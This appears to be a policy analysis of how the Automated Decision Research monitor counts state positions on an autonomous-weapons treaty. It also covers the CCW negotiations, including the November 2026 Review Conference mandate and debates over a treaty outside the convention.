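ADR also records how often countries speak, and this count is less favourable to the treaty than ADR's headline total. At the GGE's March 2026 session, 49 countries spoke for themselves or on behalf of a group. Russia, Austria, Pakistan, the United States and Brazil, in that order, each spoke at least ten times.

Supporters made up only half of the 26 most active countries (13, against 8 opponents and 5 undeclared), compared with two-thirds of all states. The difference is greater for the opponents, who are 6 per cent of all states but were 31 per cent of the most active. ADR does not name the eight, but its list of frequent speakers includes exactly eight of the twelve opponents: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only Belarus, Estonia, North Korea and Poland are missing. (ADR's list is one name short,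 since it mentions 21 countries in the second tier and names 20.)

By the last morning of the September session, 53 states had made national statements. Only Russia, the United States and South Korea, which all oppose a treaty, had spoken ten times or more.

Some of this imbalance comes from the way ADR counts. When one delegate speaks for the whole African Group, that single intervention represents dozens of governments, while Russia and the United States each speak only for themselves. The GGE is also a CCW body, so the two-thirds figure, which includes countries outside the convention, is not quite the right baseline. And a state that dislikes a draft has more reason to keep asking for changes than one that is happy with it. But a listener in the room would still have heard a much more even argument than the monitor's totals suggest.

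### What do the supporters agree on?

A state's support for "a legally binding instrument" is little indication of what it thinks the instrument should contain. According to the summary on the Stop Killer Robots website, ADR's 2023 paper on human control found common ground among governments that use different phrases, and it focuses on three areas that could provide a technical basis for rules.

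This is useful for anyone drafting a treaty, but the paper's purpose was to find convergence, so it is weaker evidence about how much states disagree. It also deals with states in general. A government can want people to stay in control of weapons and still think existing law is enough to ensure it.

States also widely agree on the two-tier approach. The Caribbean Community's 2023 declaration, for example, would prohibit unpredictable or uncontrollable weapons that can use force without meaningful human control, prohibit those designed or used against people, and regulate the rest. According to Human Rights Watch, most of the states calling for a treaty at the New York talks in May 2025 wanted a strict prohibition on unpredictable systems.

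Autonomous weapons that target people are more divisive. Fiji, Kiribati and the Caribbean states want to ban them, but only 12 of the 58 submissions that ADR tallied in 2024 mentioned the need for a ban. Stop Killer Robots complained in August 2026 that states had not addressed these weapons in the GGE's text. A treaty based closely on the draft that 76 states have accepted could therefore leave out a ban that the campaign considers essential.

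## How is the monitor used, and has it affected the negotiations?

Campaigners use the State Positions monitor mainly to show governments that most of the world already wants a treaty. In its August 2026 briefing, Stop Killer Robots began its case for negotiations with the figure of 130 countries, which it linked to the monitor. It then gave the smaller number of countries that were ready to negotiate on the GGE's text, 66 of which were CCW parties. The campaign needed the total of 130 to suggest worldwide demand, but some of those countries have no vote in the CCW. It also needed the 66 because they made up just over half of the parties, and it believed that a simple majority could start a negotiation.

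### Who cites the monitor

ADR presented its work to diplomats in May 2023, and the Future of Life Institute's 2024 guide for diplomats refers readers to the monitor for current positions. In *Code and Conflict*, published by the New York office of the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, Elizabeth Minor (2025) cites the monitor for the statement that over 120 states support negotiating a binding instrument. By August 2026 Minor was the campaign's head of policy and the contact for its briefing, although her paper looks like outside research.

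For her own analysis, Minor sorts governments differently from ADR. She puts France, Germany, the United Kingdom and Japan in a middle group that broadly supports the two-tier approach but has mixed views on whether it should be law. At about the same time, ADR counted the United Kingdom and Japan among the twelve opponents. A campaigner deciding which governments to lobby would probably find Minor's grouping more useful, since it separates those that might be persuaded from those that almost certainly won't be.

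Journalists mostly mention the total in a single line of background. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), a Newsweek article published as the Review Conference opened, credited the 130 to Stop Killer Robots, so readers can at least tell that the number comes from a campaign. It did not mention ADR. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) stated the figure as a fact and linked to the monitor. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which also campaigns on international law.

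In September 2026, Human Rights Watch used ADR's narrower counts of 76 states and 70 CCW parties, crediting the count of 70 to Stop Killer Robots. It also wrote that a record number of states supported "negotiations on legally binding rules", but ADR had noted that some of the 76 had not explicitly supported a legal instrument.

Newsweek, a foundation's policy paper and a Human Rights Watch article all relied on ADR for these figures, so a reader who saw them in all three could wrongly think that several organisations had counted separately and agreed.

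### Could 70 states start a negotiation?

The treaty text supports the campaign's claim that 65 parties could force a negotiating conference under Article 8. Any party may propose a new protocol at any time, as UNODA confirms, and the Secretary-General then asks all the parties whether to convene a conference. For amendments, the article requires a conference if a majority of at least eighteen parties agrees, according to the English text in East Germany's law gazette, the *Gesetzblatt* (1984). The same threshold applies to new protocols. The United Nations now lists 128 parties, so a majority is 65 and the minimum of eighteen no longer matters.

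ADR's 70 parties are therefore five more than necessary. That margin is thin because the treaty requires a majority of all parties, so a government that ignored the Secretary-General's letter would have the same effect as one that refused.

An Article 8 conference would also negotiate a binding protocol, while the 70 states had agreed only to "an instrument". If six of them did not want a binding agreement and did not join the request, it would fail. ADR does not say how many of the states without a declared position on a treaty are CCW parties.

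The 47-country statement calls for negotiations "within the CCW", which is compatible with Article 8 because a new protocol would belong to the convention. But the statement also promises a "consensus outcome", which is harder to reconcile with a request designed to bypass the states that object.

The text also changed within days of the last version that Automated Decision Research (ADR) says these states had endorsed. The GGE adopted its final report in the early hours of 5 September, after Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes. Human Rights Watch lists the deletions, which include references to the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, and predictability and reliability. It still considered the result a sufficient basis for negotiations. Most of the 70 states might agree, but ADR completed its count before they could respond to the final text.

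Even a successful request would only produce a conference. Under Article 8, the conference adopts a protocol in the same manner as the convention, and states adopted the convention by consensus in 1980. Russia or the United States could attend and argue that consensus was still required. The campaign's briefing explains how a majority can convene the conference, but not how the conference would reach a decision.

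Stop Killer Robots presented Article 8 as a fallback if the Review Conference could not agree on a mandate, and told governments that starting negotiations mattered more than the choice of forum.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made the most ambitious proposal. They wanted an expert group to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and to submit a draft protocol that year. On 23 October, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower schedule, with 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and another 15 in 2028.

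Six days later, the First Committee called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported 163 votes in favour, 5 against and 9 abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted no.

The United States wanted five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument. In a working paper of 4 November, which Edwards summarises, it argued that governments could adopt non-binding rules faster and update them as the technology changed. It also argued that nobody had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomy could help armies comply with the law and reduce the risk to civilians. Russia, according to Løvold, also preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines.

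Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, that most CCW parties supported negotiations on binding rules. Two diplomats told her that a compromise was possible by the end of the week, perhaps an agreement with both binding and non-binding elements.

Løvold (2026) had reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats expected Russia to object to observers such as the European Union taking the floor, and Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on Monday. Early in the week, a clear majority of states nevertheless backed a protocol by 2028, and about a dozen supported a one-year deadline. At the midpoint, Stop Killer Robots announced its count of 98 supporters. The same day, the Red Cross warned in *Autonomous weapons* (ICRC, 2026) that states "must act now" to preserve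 meaningful human control.

Løvold describes how the proposal then shrank behind closed doors:

| Time | Proposed mandate |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol, with a draft by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
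| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

The compromise that the diplomats had described to Reuters on Monday was therefore under discussion by Friday night, and Russia would not accept even a weaker version. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, confirmed in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". He still expected the process to establish which weapons the law could forbid and which it could regulate.

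The instrument may still become a protocol, but any party can prevent that. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the agreement a "significant achievement". She conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". In October it had said that a mandate without a specified outcome would be a waste of resources "that states should reject". None of the treaty's supporters followed that advice, though any of them could have blocked the final text.

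The supporters did gain something, because the parties were now to elaborate an instrument rather than the "possible measures" agreed in 2021. The United States had asked for five years and an explicitly non-binding result, but it accepted two years with the legal form left open. It kept its veto, so whether this is much of a concession depends on what it does in 2028.

Accounts differ on how much the United States was to blame. Løvold writes that the United States and Russia both got what they wanted. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, describes diplomats accusing Russia of filibustering while American delegates sought consensus. Both may be accurate, because the United States had little need to obstruct a text that Russia was already weakening.

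According to the same summary, South Korea, Japan, Turkey, the United Kingdom, France and Germany also resisted binding rules and advocated a non-binding agreement. The summary also describes European and NATO states as supporting or accepting a new protocol, so at least some of these governments may have been more flexible than the first description suggests. If that description is right, though, Germany did not push for a CCW protocol when it mattered most, even though ADR recorded it in 2024 as wanting one.

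### Did the monitor change any government's position?

Neither the campaign's briefing nor the reports from Geneva credit the monitor with changing a state's position or show that it affected the mandate. The decisive objections came from Russia, whose head of delegation reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. A higher count of supporters probably wouldn't have changed Russia's position.

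The joint statements that Brazil and the African Group organised are a more obvious explanation than ADR's counting for the rise in the number of states ready to negotiate.

An indirect effect is plausible. Without ADR's list, few people would have known that a majority of the CCW's parties had come to support negotiations on the GGE's text. Three days after ADR published the figure, Human Rights Watch called it "the strongest political momentum yet" for a CCW treaty process. A hesitant government may have found it easier to sign a statement or support a mandate when it knew that others would do the same. But none of these sources quotes a diplomat saying that this happened.

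There is also little sign that isolation swayed the main opponents. Three weeks after voting almost alone against the First Committee's resolution, Russia and the United States still resisted a binding mandate. The shorter American timetable is the best evidence that pressure had some effect, though the United States may have accepted it because the text committed it to so little.

### Would a treaty without the military powers matter?

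Supporters of a treaty now want to use their majority in a forum that doesn't require consensus. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, urged dissatisfied states to take the issue to "an assembly where their voices will be heard". Minor had argued in 2025 that the CCW would not agree to negotiate. She suggested a General Assembly mandate or an independent process. Any state could convene an independent process and would then control the starting text. Countries outside the CCW would also gain a say. According to Bot Mutiny, Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair of the talks on the last day in Geneva over the exclusion of non-members.

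One objection to a treaty is that Russia, the United States and Israel, which develop these weapons, could refuse to join and continue developing them. The United States argues in its working paper that a treaty would create separate legal regimes for countries that ratified it and those that did not. A government with a hostile neighbour has reason to worry that it might give up weapons that its enemy kept.

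The CCW partly deals with that worry through reciprocity. Under Article 7 of the convention, its rules bind a party in relation to a non-party only if the non-party accepts and applies them. This protects members from one-sided limits, but a protocol might have little effect in a war against a state that had rejected it. An independent treaty could omit this condition, though some governments would then be less willing to join.

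Stop Killer Robots replies that the states that "still value international law" should go ahead anyway, to protect civilians and keep existing norms from eroding. Minor adds that a treaty would give governments a standard for judging the behaviour of states that stayed out, which they could back with political pressure and practical measures. She points to landmines, which states dealt with in the CCW before also agreeing a separate treaty.

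That precedent has become less encouraging. Minor herself reports that some countries have left, or considered leaving, the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. She thinks this is a mistake because the weapons have little military value and do lasting harm to civilians. But if governments that feel threatened abandon a ban on weapons of little value, they may be even less willing to keep a ban on weapons they consider essential.

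The ICRC has concentrated on getting negotiations started and on what the rules should contain. Richard Lennane, its disarmament adviser, welcomed the seven countries' proposal for a CCW protocol as a response to the joint appeal by the ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General. In his statement, he didn't address whether a treaty would be worth having without the major powers. The ICRC disputes the American view that existing law is enough. In a 2021 position quoted by Minor, it said it was "difficult to envisage" combat in which autonomous weapons that target people would not pose a significant risk of violations. The American claim that autonomy can protect civilians may still hold for other systems, such as missile defences.

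Minor's middle group probably matters more to what a treaty outside the CCW could achieve than Russia and the United States, which are unlikely to join soon. She writes that a successful treaty would need states that are pursuing autonomy in weapons but also see the value of common standards, and that such states are generally cautious about any discussion outside the GGE. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and Japan fit that description. If they joined, the treaty would restrict several advanced militaries even without the two largest opponents. Otherwise, many of its members would be giving up weapons they had little prospect of building.
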